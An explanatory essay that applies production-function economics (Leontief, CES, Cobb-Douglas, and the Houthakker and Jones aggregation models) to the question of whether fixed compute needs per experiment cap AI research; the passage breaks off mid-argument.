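# Rigid experiments and flexible research: does a fixed compute need per experiment make AI research as a whole rigid?

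## When is research rigid in its need for compute?

AI research has two main inputs, labor and computing power (compute). People, and increasingly AI systems, think of ideas, write code and interpret results, while computer chips train and test the models used to try out those ideas. A single experiment often needs a fixed amount of compute. For example, to learn whether a change to a model's design helps, a team has to train a model with that change, and adding a second team does not reduce the compute that the training run needs. If every experiment is like this, must a laboratory with unlimited researchers and a fixed stock of chips stall?

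Economists and AI researchers disagree on this question because AI systems now do part of the research themselves, and each gain in their efficiency lets the same chips run more of them. If their labour can replace compute in experiments, AI could perhaps speed up its own development without more hardware. Otherwise, the process would gradually stop for lack of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) set out this objection and try to test it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

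### Production functions and substitution

A production function gives the most output obtainable from given amounts of inputs. Here the output is useful research results, and the inputs are research compute (K) and cognitive labour (L). Research compute is the computing power that a laboratory uses for experiments. It excludes compute used for the final training runs that produce a finished model and for serving customers.

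Cognitive labour is thinking work, whether humans or AI systems do it. AI agents at AI companies already write and run code and carry out experiments, according to the *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute published in November 2026. The chips that run such agents therefore count as labour, though this is easy to miss because they are also called compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), for example, models AI research with a fixed stock of chips that run only AI researchers. Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute but grants that it could be a separate bottleneck.

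The most rigid production function, named after the economist Wassily Leontief, uses inputs in fixed proportions. A Leontief technique's output is the smaller of bK and aL, where K is compute, L is labour, b is the technique's compute efficiency (output per unit of compute) and a is its labour efficiency (output per unit of labour). If an experiment needs 10 units of compute and one person-week, a laboratory with 100 units of compute and 10 person-weeks can run ten of them. It can still run only ten if it has 1,000 person-weeks and the same compute.

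The function that Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas introduced in 1928 is far more flexible. In it, output is proportional to a power of each input. Suppose both powers are one half, so that output is the square root of K times the square root of L. Then 100 units of each input give an output of 100. Raising labour to 400 while compute stays at 100 gives 200, and raising it to 10,000 gives 1,000. Each extra researcher adds less output than the one before but always adds some, and output can grow without limit even if compute stays fixed.

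The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how rigid or flexible research is in its need for compute. It is the percentage change in the ratio of inputs used when their relative price changes by one percent. John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced it independently in 1932 and 1933 (HET Website, *The Elasticity of Substitution*). Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute. A laboratory with a σ of 1, the Cobb-Douglas value, doubles its compute per researcher. At a σ of 0.5, it raises compute per researcher by about 41 percent. At a σ of 0, the Leontief case, it keeps compute per researcher the same because no other proportion works.

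A single formula covers the whole range. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow published it in 1961, in a collaboration whose history Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, reconstructs from archives. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs, the function is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

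When σ is below 1, ρ is negative (some textbooks, including HET Website's, write it with the opposite sign), and economists call the inputs gross complements. As labour grows, the term L^ρ shrinks towards zero and output approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ) times K. When σ is above 1, the inputs are gross substitutes and output has no such ceiling. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

The table holds compute at 1 and multiplies labour. Its third row uses ρ = −0.2, as does the worked example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that applies the CES function to AI research.

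| Production function | L = 1 | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief, σ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| CES, σ = 0.83 | 1 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| Cobb-Douglas, σ = 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | none |
| CES, σ = 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

A tenfold increase in labour multiplies research output by 2.8 if σ is 0.83 and by 3.2 if σ is 1, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data. After a thousandfold increase, the two outputs differ by a factor of three. Beyond that, output hits a ceiling if σ is 0.83 but keeps growing if σ is 1. A laboratory's past experience with modest changes in staff may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if it added a vast number of AI researchers.

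### Two kinds of experiment on one stock of chips

A laboratory can choose among all the techniques it knows, so its overall flexibility can differ from that of any single technique. *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones, 2004) centers on this distinction. The local production function describes what one technique can do, while the global production function describes the best a producer can do by choosing among all known techniques. In Jones's account, a producer who wants to use a very different ratio of inputs needs a new technique suited to that ratio, because an old one is of little use there.

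An invented example shows how research as a whole can be flexible even when each experiment is rigid. A laboratory has 100 units of compute and can run two kinds of experiment, both perfectly rigid. The large kind trains a big model and takes little staff time. The small kind uses a tiny model, but researchers have to spend weeks designing the test and working out what its result implies for bigger models.

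| Experiment | Compute | Person-weeks | Worth | Worth per unit of compute | Worth per person-week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Small | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |

With 10 person-weeks, the laboratory gets the most value by running ten large experiments, worth 100 in total. These use every chip, leaving no compute for an eleventh large experiment, so more staff would at first seem useless.

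With more staff, however, the laboratory can cancel one large experiment and run ten small ones instead. The swap uses the same 10 units of compute. It takes 49 more person-weeks (50 instead of 1) and adds 20 to the total worth (30 instead of 10). After five swaps, the laboratory uses 255 person-weeks and produces a total worth of 200. After ten, when it has no large experiments left to cancel, it uses 500 person-weeks and produces 300.

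| Person-weeks available | Large experiments | Small experiments | Compute used | Total worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 255 | 5 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 500 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

Labour can make up for lost compute here, which is impossible with either kind of experiment alone. If the laboratory with 255 person-weeks loses one unit of compute, it can keep its output at 200 by shifting slightly towards small experiments, which takes 2.35 extra person-weeks (counting fractions of experiments, which is reasonable for an average over a long period). But if the laboratory with 500 person-weeks loses one unit, its output falls to 297, and hiring more people cannot restore it.

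So a laboratory can use more labour by changing its mix of rigid experiments, and a fixed compute need per experiment does not by itself make the laboratory rigid. But it can't use any more labour once all the chips are running the type of experiment that needs the least compute per unit of useful output. That amount of compute, the lowest across all available techniques, is the compute floor. In the example the floor is one third of a unit, so 100 units of compute give an output ceiling of 300.

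The floor depends on an experiment's value as well as its size, and the example is most open to challenge on the value it assumes. Suppose findings from tiny models often fail to hold in large ones, so a small experiment is worth 1 instead of 3. It then yields no more per unit of compute than a large experiment, the swap gains nothing, and the laboratory stays at 100 however many people it hires. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Josephson treats whether improvements carry over from small models to larger ones as a crux in the debate over AI speeding up its own progress.

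Some sceptics go further and hold that only near-frontier experiments count, meaning those that use a sizeable fraction, such as 1 percent, of the compute of the largest current training run. On that view, the compute needed per experiment grows with the largest training run. If that run grows tenfold while research compute stays the same, a laboratory can run only a tenth as many near-frontier experiments. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with the size of training runs. They also judge the existing evidence on substitution between labour and experimental compute inconclusive.

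The example can also err in the opposite direction, since a real laboratory has more than two kinds of experiment to choose from. Add a third kind, which takes a tenth of a unit of compute and 5 person-weeks and is worth 1. It yields 10 per unit of compute, so the floor drops to a tenth of a unit and the ceiling rises to 1,000, which the laboratory reaches at 5,000 person-weeks. Returns to labour diminish along the way. A person-week adds 10 at the start, about 0.41 while small experiments replace large ones, and about 0.16 while the third kind replaces small ones. A graph of output against labour therefore has three straight segments, each flatter than the last. With hundreds of kinds of experiment, the graph would look more like a curve, whose shape would depend on how common the very efficient kinds are.

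### Heights and incomes

Hendrik Houthakker in the 1950s and Jones half a century later showed that the curve can be Cobb-Douglas if the techniques' efficiencies follow a Pareto distribution. Jones explains what is special about this distribution by comparing people's heights with their incomes.

Suppose we draw Americans at random and keep track of the tallest person and the highest earner so far. If the tallest is 6 feet 6 inches and someone taller turns up, the chance that the newcomer is more than 5 percent taller, or nearly 6 feet 10, is small. That chance shrinks as the record rises, because nobody is ten feet tall. If the highest income is $240,000 a year and someone turns up who earns more, the chance that this person beats the record by more than 5 percent is about the same as if the record were $2.4 million. Jones cites the economist Emmanuel Saez, who found this constancy in American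 incomes of 1992 and 1993, from $100,000 to $30 million.

A Pareto distribution has exactly this property. The chance that a draw exceeds x is (x/m)^(−k), where m is the smallest possible value and k is the tail exponent. If k is 1, doubling x halves the chance of exceeding it; if k is 2, doubling x cuts the chance to a quarter. A lower exponent means a heavier tail, with extreme values more common. The exponent also determines how far a new record typically exceeds the old one. However high the old record is, half of the draws that break it exceed it by a factor of at least 2^(1/k), which is a gain of 100 percent when k is 1, 41 percent when k is 2 and 15 percent when k is 5.

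Each technique has a labour efficiency, with tail exponent α, and a compute efficiency, with tail exponent β. For a laboratory short of chips, β matters most directly, because the technique with the highest compute efficiency sets the compute floor.

Let N be the number of techniques the laboratory has discovered so far. If compute efficiencies are distributed like heights, the best one soon stops improving much as N grows, and the compute floor stays roughly where it is. If they are distributed like incomes, the best one keeps improving, roughly in proportion to N^(1/β). The laboratory still has a floor at any given moment, because N is finite, but further search keeps lowering it. Enough extra labour on the techniques the laboratory already knows will eventually reach that floor. With a β of 2, a laboratory that quadruples its number of techniques can expect to halve its compute floor.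 In the two-experiment example, halving the floor would raise the ceiling from 300 to 600 without any new chips.

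## How did Houthakker get a flexible total from rigid producers?

The Dutch economist Hendrik Houthakker took a collection of rigid producers, none of whom could search for better techniques, and worked out how much they could make together from given amounts of two inputs. With one assumption about how the producers differ, the answer is a Cobb-Douglas function. He published the result in 1955 in *The Pareto Distribution and the Cobb-Douglas Production Function in Activity Analysis*. Activity analysis treats production as a set of separate activities, each with its own recipe, and looks for the most efficient combination of them.

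The laboratory with large and small experiments could run as many of either kind as its inputs allowed. When inputs are the only limit, a laboratory with two of them never needs more than two kinds of experiment at once to get the most from its inputs. This follows from a theorem that Chambers and Toda (2023) prove in *Linearity, Geometry, and Substitution in Aggregate Production* for producers whose output grows in proportion to their inputs. By contrast, each of Houthakker's producers has a limited capacity. Once the best one reaches capacity, further output has to come from the next best, so a great many operate at once.

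### Running or idle

Each producer is a plant with two inputs, labour and compute. In a laboratory, a plant might be a line of experiments that is worth pursuing only up to a point. Each plant uses a Leontief technique that needs l units of labour and c units of compute per unit of output. If labour costs w per unit and compute costs r, a unit of output costs wl + rc to make. Output sells for 1, so the plant runs at full capacity if this cost is below 1 and stays idle if it is above 1.

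We can plot each plant as a point, with its labour need on the horizontal axis and its compute need on the vertical axis. The plants that run lie below a straight line that meets the labour axis at 1/w and the compute axis at 1/r. When prices change, the line tilts or shifts, so some plants close and others open, but none changes its recipe.

An oil tanker is an example of such a plant. It needs a fixed crew and a fixed amount of fuel per voyage, and its capacity is limited. When freight rates fall, its owner has to either keep it sailing or leave it idle. Agaltsov, Molchanov and Shananin (2017) mention in *Inverse problems in models of resource distribution* that economists used the model to study the crisis of the Norwegian tanker fleet in the 1960s. The paper uses the name Houthakker-Johansen model because Johansen developed the model further.

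The prices need not come from a market. Suppose a planner has fixed amounts of labour and compute and wants the most output. Agaltsov and colleagues cite a theorem that the planner's best choice is the one a market would make at some pair of prices, with profitable plants running fully and unprofitable ones idle. Each price is the output that one more unit of that input would add. A research director who divides a fixed stock of chips among projects therefore faces the same problem, even if the director never pays for chips by the hour.

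### Eight times the labour

In the simplest case, capacity is spread evenly over the whole plane. The plants in any 1-by-1 square can together make one unit of output, so total output is the area of the triangle under the line.

Suppose there are 36 units of labour and 36 of compute. Both inputs are used up when the line runs from 6 on the labour axis to 6 on the compute axis, so w and r are both 1/6. The triangle under the line has an area of 18, so output is 18. The triangle's average point is a third of the way along each of the two sides on the axes, so the plants that run need an average of 2 units of labour and 2 of compute per unit of output. Producing 18 units therefore takes 36 of each input, which is the amount available.

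If labour rises to 288 and compute stays at 36, the wage falls to 1/24 and the price of compute rises to 1/3, so the line runs from 24 on the labour axis to 3 on the compute axis. The triangle under the line has an area of 36. Its plants need on average 8 units of labour and 1 of compute per unit of output, which again uses up both inputs exactly. Output has doubled with eight times the labour and no extra compute.

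| Plants | Output | Labour used | Compute used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run before and after | 12.9 | 30.1 | 16.2 |
| Close when labour becomes plentiful | 5.1 | 5.9 | 19.8 |
| Open when labour becomes plentiful | 23.1 | 257.9 | 19.8 |

The plants that close were using more than half of all the compute to make less than a third of the output. The plants that open take over those 19.8 units of compute and make four and a half times as much output with them, but they use an enormous amount of labour. This is the same swap as cancelling a large experiment to run ten small ones, except that here the swaps range continuously from very attractive to barely worthwhile.

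The change in prices also shows how flexible the total is. Wages fall to an eighth of their former level relative to the price of compute, and compute per worker also falls to an eighth. So σ is 1 for the total, although it is 0 inside every plant.

The same reasoning works for any amounts of the inputs. The triangle has sides 1/w and 1/r, so output Y is 1/(2wr). The average labour need is a third of 1/w, so L = Y/(3w), and in the same way K = Y/(3r). Multiplying these two gives LK = Y²/(9wr). Since 1/(wr) equals 2Y, the prices drop out:

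Y³ = 4.5 LK, or Y ≈ 1.65 (LK)^(1/3).

Labour and compute each have an exponent of one third, so output doubles whenever either of them rises eightfold.

### The general formula

Houthakker's result covers more than an even spread. Let the density of capacity at the point (l, c) be

A l^(u−1) c^(v−1),

where A sets the overall amount of capacity, and u and v are positive numbers that describe how it thins out or piles up towards the axes. The even spread is the case u = v = 1. If v is above 1, plants with very small compute needs are scarce. If v is below 1, they are plentiful.

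Total output is the sum of this density over all plants that run, which means the integral over the region where wl + rc is at most 1. To evaluate it, measure each need by its cost, writing s for wl and t for rc. The region becomes a fixed triangle, s + t ≤ 1, whatever the prices are, and the prices come out in front of the integral:

Y = A D w^(−u) r^(−v).

D is the integral of s^(u−1) t^(v−1) over that fixed triangle. It depends only on u and v, and equals one half when both are 1.

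Total labour is the same integral with each plant's output multiplied by its labour need. Over the fixed triangle, the average of s is u/(1 + u + v) and the average of t is v/(1 + u + v), so

wL = uY/(1 + u + v) and rK = vY/(1 + u + v).

Labour thus receives a constant share of the value of output, as does compute, and constant shares are a well-known mark of a Cobb-Douglas function. The last step is to solve these two equations for w and r and put the answers into the equation for Y. This leaves

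Y = C L^(u/(1+u+v)) K^(v/(1+u+v)).

The constant C satisfies C^(1+u+v) = A D (1 + u + v)^(u+v) / (u^u v^v), so it depends on A, u and v but not on prices. When A, u and v all equal 1, C is the cube root of 4.5, or about 1.65, as before. Agaltsov and colleagues give the same function and the density it comes from. They attribute the total's flexibility to the industry using some plants more heavily than others.

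The exponent on labour determines how much extra labour raises output. If v is 2 instead of 1, while u stays at 1, the exponent on labour drops from a third to a quarter, and eight times the labour multiplies output by only 1.7. If v is one half, the exponent is 0.4 and output rises 2.3-fold. Labour substitutes better for compute when many plants need very little compute.

### Plants that need almost nothing

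The Pareto distribution mentioned in the title of Houthakker's paper is implicit in the derivation above. The derivation describes plants by their needs, and a plant's efficiency, which is the inverse of its need, follows a Pareto distribution.

Under the even spread, among plants whose compute needs lie between 0 and 1, a tenth of capacity has a need below 0.1, and so an efficiency above 10, while a hundredth has a need below 0.01, and so an efficiency above 100. The share of capacity above a given efficiency is therefore inversely proportional to that efficiency, which means efficiency follows a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1. For other values of v, the share with a compute need below x is proportional to x^v, so the share with an efficiency above z is proportional to z^(−v). The powers u and v in the density are therefore the tail exponents α and β of labour efficiency and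 compute efficiency.

The result also requires capacity to extend down to plants that need almost no compute. Agaltsov and colleagues call this feature a "horn of plenty" and take it as a reason to look critically at the Cobb-Douglas function, despite its popularity in empirical work. If every plant needed at least one unit of compute per unit of output, the available compute would again cap total output.

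The formula also assumes that there are always more labour-hungry plants to open, but a Pareto distribution has a lowest possible efficiency, and so a highest possible need. Suppose that in the even case no plant needs more than 12 units of labour per unit of output. With 36 units of compute, the formula then holds exactly until labour reaches about 102 and output about 25. Output rises a little further but stops for good at 29.4, when labour reaches about 176. By then the plants with the lowest compute needs are all full, and the idle plants need more compute than those already running. A heavy tail of compute efficiency cannot prevent this if the capacity of the efficient plants runs out.

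The amount of capacity that lies near zero is therefore an empirical question, and other distributions give other totals. For example, Levhari used the same method in 1968 to obtain a CES function.

### What economists took the result to show

Houthakker's title describes the result as activity analysis, which Chambers and Toda trace to Koopmans's 1951 work. Jones reads it as a result about aggregation. On this reading, Houthakker showed that a whole economy or industry can behave as if it had a Cobb-Douglas production function even when no firm in it has one, but not that a single firm can replace one input with another.

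Economists cared about this because they were using aggregate production functions without a good justification. Firms own many different kinds of machines, and the known conditions for treating them all as a single quantity called "capital" were severe. *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates* (Brown 1980) describes how Houthakker avoided some of these conditions by making an assumption about how firms are distributed, where others had restricted each firm's production function. The drawback, in Brown's view, is that the result depends on that distribution and on whether it stays the same.

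Brown had doubts on this point because the function describes the short run, in which the set of plants is fixed. Building new plants or scrapping old ones may shift the distribution, and with it the aggregate function. Brown asks whether firms entering an industry have the same spread of efficiencies as those leaving it, and notes that technical progress that saves more of one input than the other would change the slope of the Pareto curve. Estimating the distribution is also at least as hard as estimating the production function directly.

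Variety among rigid plants does not guarantee a Cobb-Douglas total. In Houthakker's derivation, the functional form comes from the density of capacity, and a different density would give a different form. Looser versions of the claim that variety is enough still appear. Posada (2025), in *Differences and Connections Between Individual (Leontief Type) Activities and Aggregate (Cobb-Douglas Type) Results*, illustrates one with an invented economy of 50 rigid establishments, but he assumes exponents of one half and then calculates the productivity term that makes the function match total output. Such a term exists for any total, so the exercise does not test whether the economy is Cobb-Douglas.

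Posada notes that a manager who expects wages to rise relative to the cost of capital cannot quickly change the input mix of an existing plant, but can design the next plant differently. Agaltsov and colleagues make the same distinction in their account of the model, where firms choose technologies on a slow timescale and decide how heavily to use their existing plants on a fast one. Houthakker's function describes the fast timescale, so its flexibility does not depend on anyone inventing or building anything.

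### Why returns diminish

In Houthakker's model with the even spread, doubling both labour and compute raises output by a factor of only 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. Output less than doubles for any u and v, because the exponents add up to (u + v)/(1 + u + v), which is below 1.

Doubling labour and compute less than doubles output because the best plants are already full, so the additional inputs have to go to plants that need more of both per unit of output. The plants are in effect a third input, which stays fixed while the other two double. Their owners earn what is left after paying for labour and compute, which is a share of 1/(1 + u + v), or one third of output in the even case. If the number of plants at every point of the plane also doubled, output would double.

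We can therefore get constant returns to scale by counting capacity as an input. Brown does so in a version where labour is the only input that plants can vary. Output is then proportional to a power of labour times a power of total capacity, with exponents that add up to 1.

*A Model of TFP* (Lagos, 2001) gets constant returns in a more elaborate setting, a labour market where firms and workers take time to find each other. (TFP is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of inputs do not explain.) Each firm installs its capital before it looks for a worker and cannot change the amount later. When the two meet, they produce x times the smaller of hours worked and capital installed, so the technology is rigid. The productivity x comes from a Pareto distribution, and a new draw replaces it from time to time. If x falls below a threshold R, the firm and the worker separate.

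Each hour of operation also has a cost, such as electricity. A match whose productivity is above R but below this cost stays together without producing anything, because the firm hopes for a better draw and does not want to search for a new worker. So at any moment some capital is running and some is idle, and the hourly cost separates the two, as Houthakker's line does.

Suppose the Pareto exponent is 3 and total hours are an eighth of installed capital. Then the most productive eighth of the matches run, with a cutoff productivity of 2R and an average of 3R. If the hourly cost falls by enough to double total hours while capital and R stay the same, the cutoff drops to 1.59R and the average to 2.38R. Output rises by 59 percent, as it would under a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of two thirds on hours and one third on capital. In general, the exponent on capital is 1 divided by the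 Pareto exponent, and the exponent on hours is 1 minus the exponent on capital.

Doubling both hours and capital doubles output in this model because each new unit of capital gets its own draw from the same distribution, so the proportion of highly productive matches stays the same. Lagos explains the contrast with Houthakker by noting that capital now takes the place of the fixed factor that Houthakker left out of his function. Overall productivity depends only on the distribution in Houthakker's model, but here it also depends on R, and therefore on decisions about when to end a match. Restrictions on firing, for example, lead firms to tolerate worse matches, which lowers productivity across Lagos's model economy.

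But the flexibility that Lagos finds depends on idle capital. His function relates output to all the capital in matched firms, whether or not it is in use, and he points out that output is simply proportional to the capital in use. More hours raise output by putting idle capital to work, so they have no further effect once every match is running. In a laboratory whose chips are busy day and night, this mechanism would offer no way to replace compute with labour. Houthakker's would, because in his model some plants stand idle but all the compute is in use from the start. Extra labour raises output by moving compute to plants that need less of it.

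Jones objects to capacity limits when the techniques are ideas. A firm that has found a better method can use it for everything it makes, and using it in one factory doesn't limit its use in another. Neither Houthakker's model nor Lagos's allows for this. Houthakker's producers have to use worse plants as they expand, and a firm in Lagos's economy can't grow at the productivity of its best match, because each extra unit of capital brings a new productivity draw. If a good idea has no capacity limit, lack of room in the best plant no longer forces producers to use the second-best, so the total's flexibility has to come from something else.

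## How did Jones get the same result from a growing stock of techniques?

Jones drops the capacity limit and lets research keep adding techniques to choose from. The model, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2005, has two inputs, capital and labour. In an AI laboratory, compute takes the place of capital.

Every technique is Leontief, so its output is the smaller of bK and aL, where b is its compute efficiency and a is its labour efficiency. Researchers can't aim their search at techniques that save compute. Each technique they find has a random a and b, drawn independently from Pareto distributions with tail exponents α and β respectively, so a technique that uses little compute is neither more nor less likely than any other to use little labour. To keep the formulas short, suppose both efficiencies have a minimum of 1. The laboratory knows N techniques and uses the one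 that gives the most output from its compute and labour.

### From one technique to the best of many

A technique yields more than some amount y only if both bK and aL exceed y. So b has to exceed y/K, which has a probability of (y/K)^(−β), and a has to exceed y/L, which has a probability of (y/L)^(−α). Because the two are independent, we can multiply them:

Chance that one technique yields more than y = K^β L^α y^(−(α+β)).

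Suppose α and β are both 1 and the laboratory has one unit of each input. A technique yields more than 10 only if both its efficiencies exceed 10, which has a chance of a tenth times a tenth, or 1 in 100. If the laboratory has four units of labour instead, a yield above 20 requires a compute efficiency above 20, which has a chance of 1 in 20, and a labour efficiency above 5, which has a chance of 1 in 5. The chance of both is again 1 in 100. Quadrupling labour therefore doubles the yield that 1 technique in 100 exceeds, just as it doubles output in a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of one half. The best technique after the increase is usually a different one, though, with a higher compute efficiency and a lower labour efficiency than the previous best.

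The laboratory uses only the best of its N techniques, so we need the chance that none of them yields more than y. If the laboratory knows 100 techniques and each has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding y, the chance that all of them fall short is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. In general it is very close to e^(−m), where m is the average number of techniques that exceed y. Jones makes this exact by letting the number of techniques itself vary at random around N, following a Poisson distribution. The economist Samuel Kortum suggested that approach to him, and an appendix shows that the result also holds without it when N is large. With m equal to N times the chance for a single technique,

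Chance that the best technique yields at most y = exp(−N K^β L^α y^(−(α+β))).

This is a Fréchet distribution, which describes the largest of many draws from a heavy-tailed distribution. Compute, labour and the number of techniques enter it only through the product N K^β L^α. Changing any of them stretches or shrinks the whole distribution without changing its shape. The average therefore has to be proportional to the amount of stretching:

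Expected output = μ (N K^β L^α)^(1/(α+β)).

The constant μ depends only on α + β, and it is finite only if α + β exceeds 1. Minimum efficiencies other than 1 change only the scale of output. So expected output is a Cobb-Douglas function, with exponents β/(α+β) on compute and α/(α+β) on labour, even though every technique uses compute and labour in fixed proportions.

Output varies around this average because the laboratory's search depends partly on luck. If α is 5 and β is 2.5, the values Jones uses in his simulations, output falls between 18 percent below the average and 23 percent above it in eight cases out of ten. The spread is wider when the tails are heavier. Output also rises with the number of techniques, but slowly at these values, with a doubling of N adding about 10 percent.

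### Why a heavier tail lowers an input's exponent

The exponent on compute, β/(α+β), measures how much output depends on the amount of compute. It falls when β falls, which happens when very compute-efficient techniques become more common. If such techniques are easy to find, a laboratory that loses chips can switch to one of them and lose little output.

In Jones's model, switching between techniques that are equally hard to find means giving up some efficiency in one input to gain it in the other. Compute efficiency, b, is proportional to a^(−α/β) among these techniques, where a is labour efficiency. If α is 5 and β is 2.5, a technique with twice the compute efficiency has 29 percent less labour efficiency. If β is 1 instead, it has 13 percent less. A laboratory that loses half its compute therefore loses 21 percent of its output when β is 2.5 and 11 percent when β is 1. If it instead gets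 ten times the labour, its output rises 4.6-fold when β is 2.5 and 6.8-fold when β is 1.

Jones first presents the model with a smooth curve of this kind, a menu from which the producer picks a and b. If a given percentage gain in one efficiency always requires the same percentage loss in the other, the menu leads to a Cobb-Douglas function. The Pareto distributions then explain why the menu would have that shape. The shape also depends on the two efficiencies being independent. Growiec (2006), in *A New Class of Production Functions*, lets them depend on each other and gets a wider class of functions that includes both Cobb-Douglas and CES.

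### Differences from Houthakker

Both models turn the same two tail exponents into a Cobb-Douglas function, but Houthakker's exponents have an extra 1 in the denominator because his plants have limited capacity. If α and β are both 1, labour's exponent is one third in Houthakker's model and one half in Jones's, so eight times the labour raises output 2-fold in Houthakker's model and 2.8-fold in Jones's. In Jones's model, a laboratory can follow the same recipe with twice the ingredients, so doubling both inputs doubles output and the exponents add up to 1.

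In Houthakker's model, a group of plants can substitute between inputs, whereas Jones applies his result to a single producer, which may be a firm, an industry or a country. Jones's model suits the question about AI research better, because a laboratory is one organisation that chooses among its own methods.

Houthakker's calculation also needs every plant to have fixed proportions. Jones assumes fixed proportions only because they make the algebra possible. He argues that the shape of any single technique hardly matters, because a producer who wants a very different ratio of inputs has to switch techniques. He could not prove this with the same formulas, so he checked it by simulation.

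### The simulations

In the first simulation, each technique is a CES function with a σ of 0.5, and the producer can use two techniques at once, as the laboratory with large and small experiments did. Jones set N to 500, α to 5 and β to 2.5. He drew a stock of about 500 techniques, picked a random amount of capital per worker and recorded the highest output per worker that the stock allowed. He repeated this 1,000 times, with a new stock each time.

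If output is a Cobb-Douglas function, the points should lie around a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a slope equal to capital's exponent, which the theory predicts is one third. Jones found a slope of 0.325, with a standard error of 0.006, a difference from one third that chance could explain. So the result holds with both a more flexible technique and a mix of techniques. But the line is an average over 1,000 different stocks. Capital per worker accounts for 73 percent of the variation in output, and much of the rest is luck in the search. A single laboratory has only one stock, so its curve would be more jagged.

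Jones's second simulation follows one economy for 100 years. It saves a fifth of its output, and its capital wears out at 5 percent a year. Cumulative research grows by 10 percent a year, which produces more than a million techniques by the end. The economy uses very few of them. It stays with one technique for years, then mixes it with another, and then moves on.

Output per worker grew by an average of 1.48 percent a year, compared with a theoretical 2 percent. Capital's share of income swung widely, whereas an exact Cobb-Douglas function would have kept it near one third. While the economy uses a single technique, capital accumulates faster than the technique can make good use of it, so capital's share falls. While the economy mixes two techniques, each extra unit of capital adds the same amount of output because it shifts a little more production to the more capital-intensive technique,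 and capital's share rises. Jones attributes the swings to gaps in the frontier, since very few techniques, even out of a million, are the best at any ratio of inputs.

These swings would make flexibility harder to measure in an AI laboratory. Compute's share corresponds to the percentage by which output rises when compute rises by one percent. While a laboratory is halfway through using one technique, this percentage could be far from its long-run average, and an estimate of σ from a few years of data could be far from its long-run average too.

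The same run illustrates Jones's second main result, which is about the direction of technical progress. The labour efficiency of the techniques in use keeps rising, but their compute efficiency (in his case, capital efficiency) shows no trend, even though the best compute efficiency that researchers have found rises without limit. This is because capital in Jones's economy grows as fast as output in the long run. With a Leontief technique that wastes no capital, output Y equals bK, where K is capital and b is capital efficiency, so b stays constant if Y and K grow at the same rate.

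A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has a K that does not grow, so its output can rise only as fast as the compute efficiency of its techniques. Jones's result about the direction of progress therefore doesn't apply to it, although the Cobb-Douglas result does. Growth is also slower without new capital. With Jones's numbers, new techniques alone would raise output by 1.3 percent a year if capital and labour stayed fixed, compared with 2 percent per worker in an economy that also accumulates capital.

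### Does steady growth require Pareto tails?

Jones's derivation depends on Pareto distributions, and his main theoretical reason for assuming them comes from earlier work on economic growth. In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), Kortum tried to explain three trends in the United States. The number of scientists and engineers in industrial research had grown enormously, productivity had grown steadily, and the yearly number of patents on domestic inventions had hardly changed. He published the final version of the argument in 1997.

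In Kortum's model, each new product idea has a quality drawn at random from a distribution that never changes. An inventor gets a patent only if the idea beats every earlier one. Whatever the distribution, the hundredth idea has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Producing the same number of patents therefore takes ever more researchers, which matches the first and third trends.

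For productivity to grow steadily from a constant flow of patents, each patent has to improve on the previous best by the same percentage on average. Kortum requires slightly more, that the whole pattern of percentage improvements be the same whatever the previous best, as it is for high incomes but not for heights. Suppose that a quarter of the ideas that beat a quality of 1 also reach 2. Then a quarter of those that reach 2 must reach 4, a quarter of those must reach 8, and so on. Each time the quality rises by a given percentage, whether 100 or 5, the chance of reaching it must shrink by the same factor. Kortum proves that only the Pareto distribution has this property.

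His argument depends on how fast the number of ideas grows, as Jones later showed. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) treats ideas as combinations of ingredients. N ingredients allow 2^N possible recipes, so if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the number of recipes grows far faster. Steady growth is then possible even with a thin-tailed distribution such as the normal, because although each improvement is small, there are more and more of them.

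The two accounts make different predictions about patents. Kortum's implies a constant flow, which fitted the data he had, since American inventors received around 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019 they received 186,000. Jones thinks the evidence now fits the thin-tailed account better, though he grants that legal changes may have altered what counts as a patent. Steady growth therefore supports Pareto tails less strongly than it seemed to when Jones wrote the 2005 article.

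Even if Kortum's argument were right about growth, it would leave a gap. His ideas differ only in overall quality, while Jones's techniques have two separate efficiencies. We can't infer from a Pareto distribution of overall quality whether compute efficiency has a heavy tail of its own, or how heavy it is, and that tail matters most to a laboratory short of chips.

### How far a finite stock stretches

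A laboratory with a finite stock of techniques has a compute floor, so the Cobb-Douglas formula, which has no ceiling, must fail at some point. Jones gives the condition in a footnote, which says that output can't be less than what the minimum efficiencies guarantee. He does not work out how far the flexibility extends, but the answer follows from the same probabilities.

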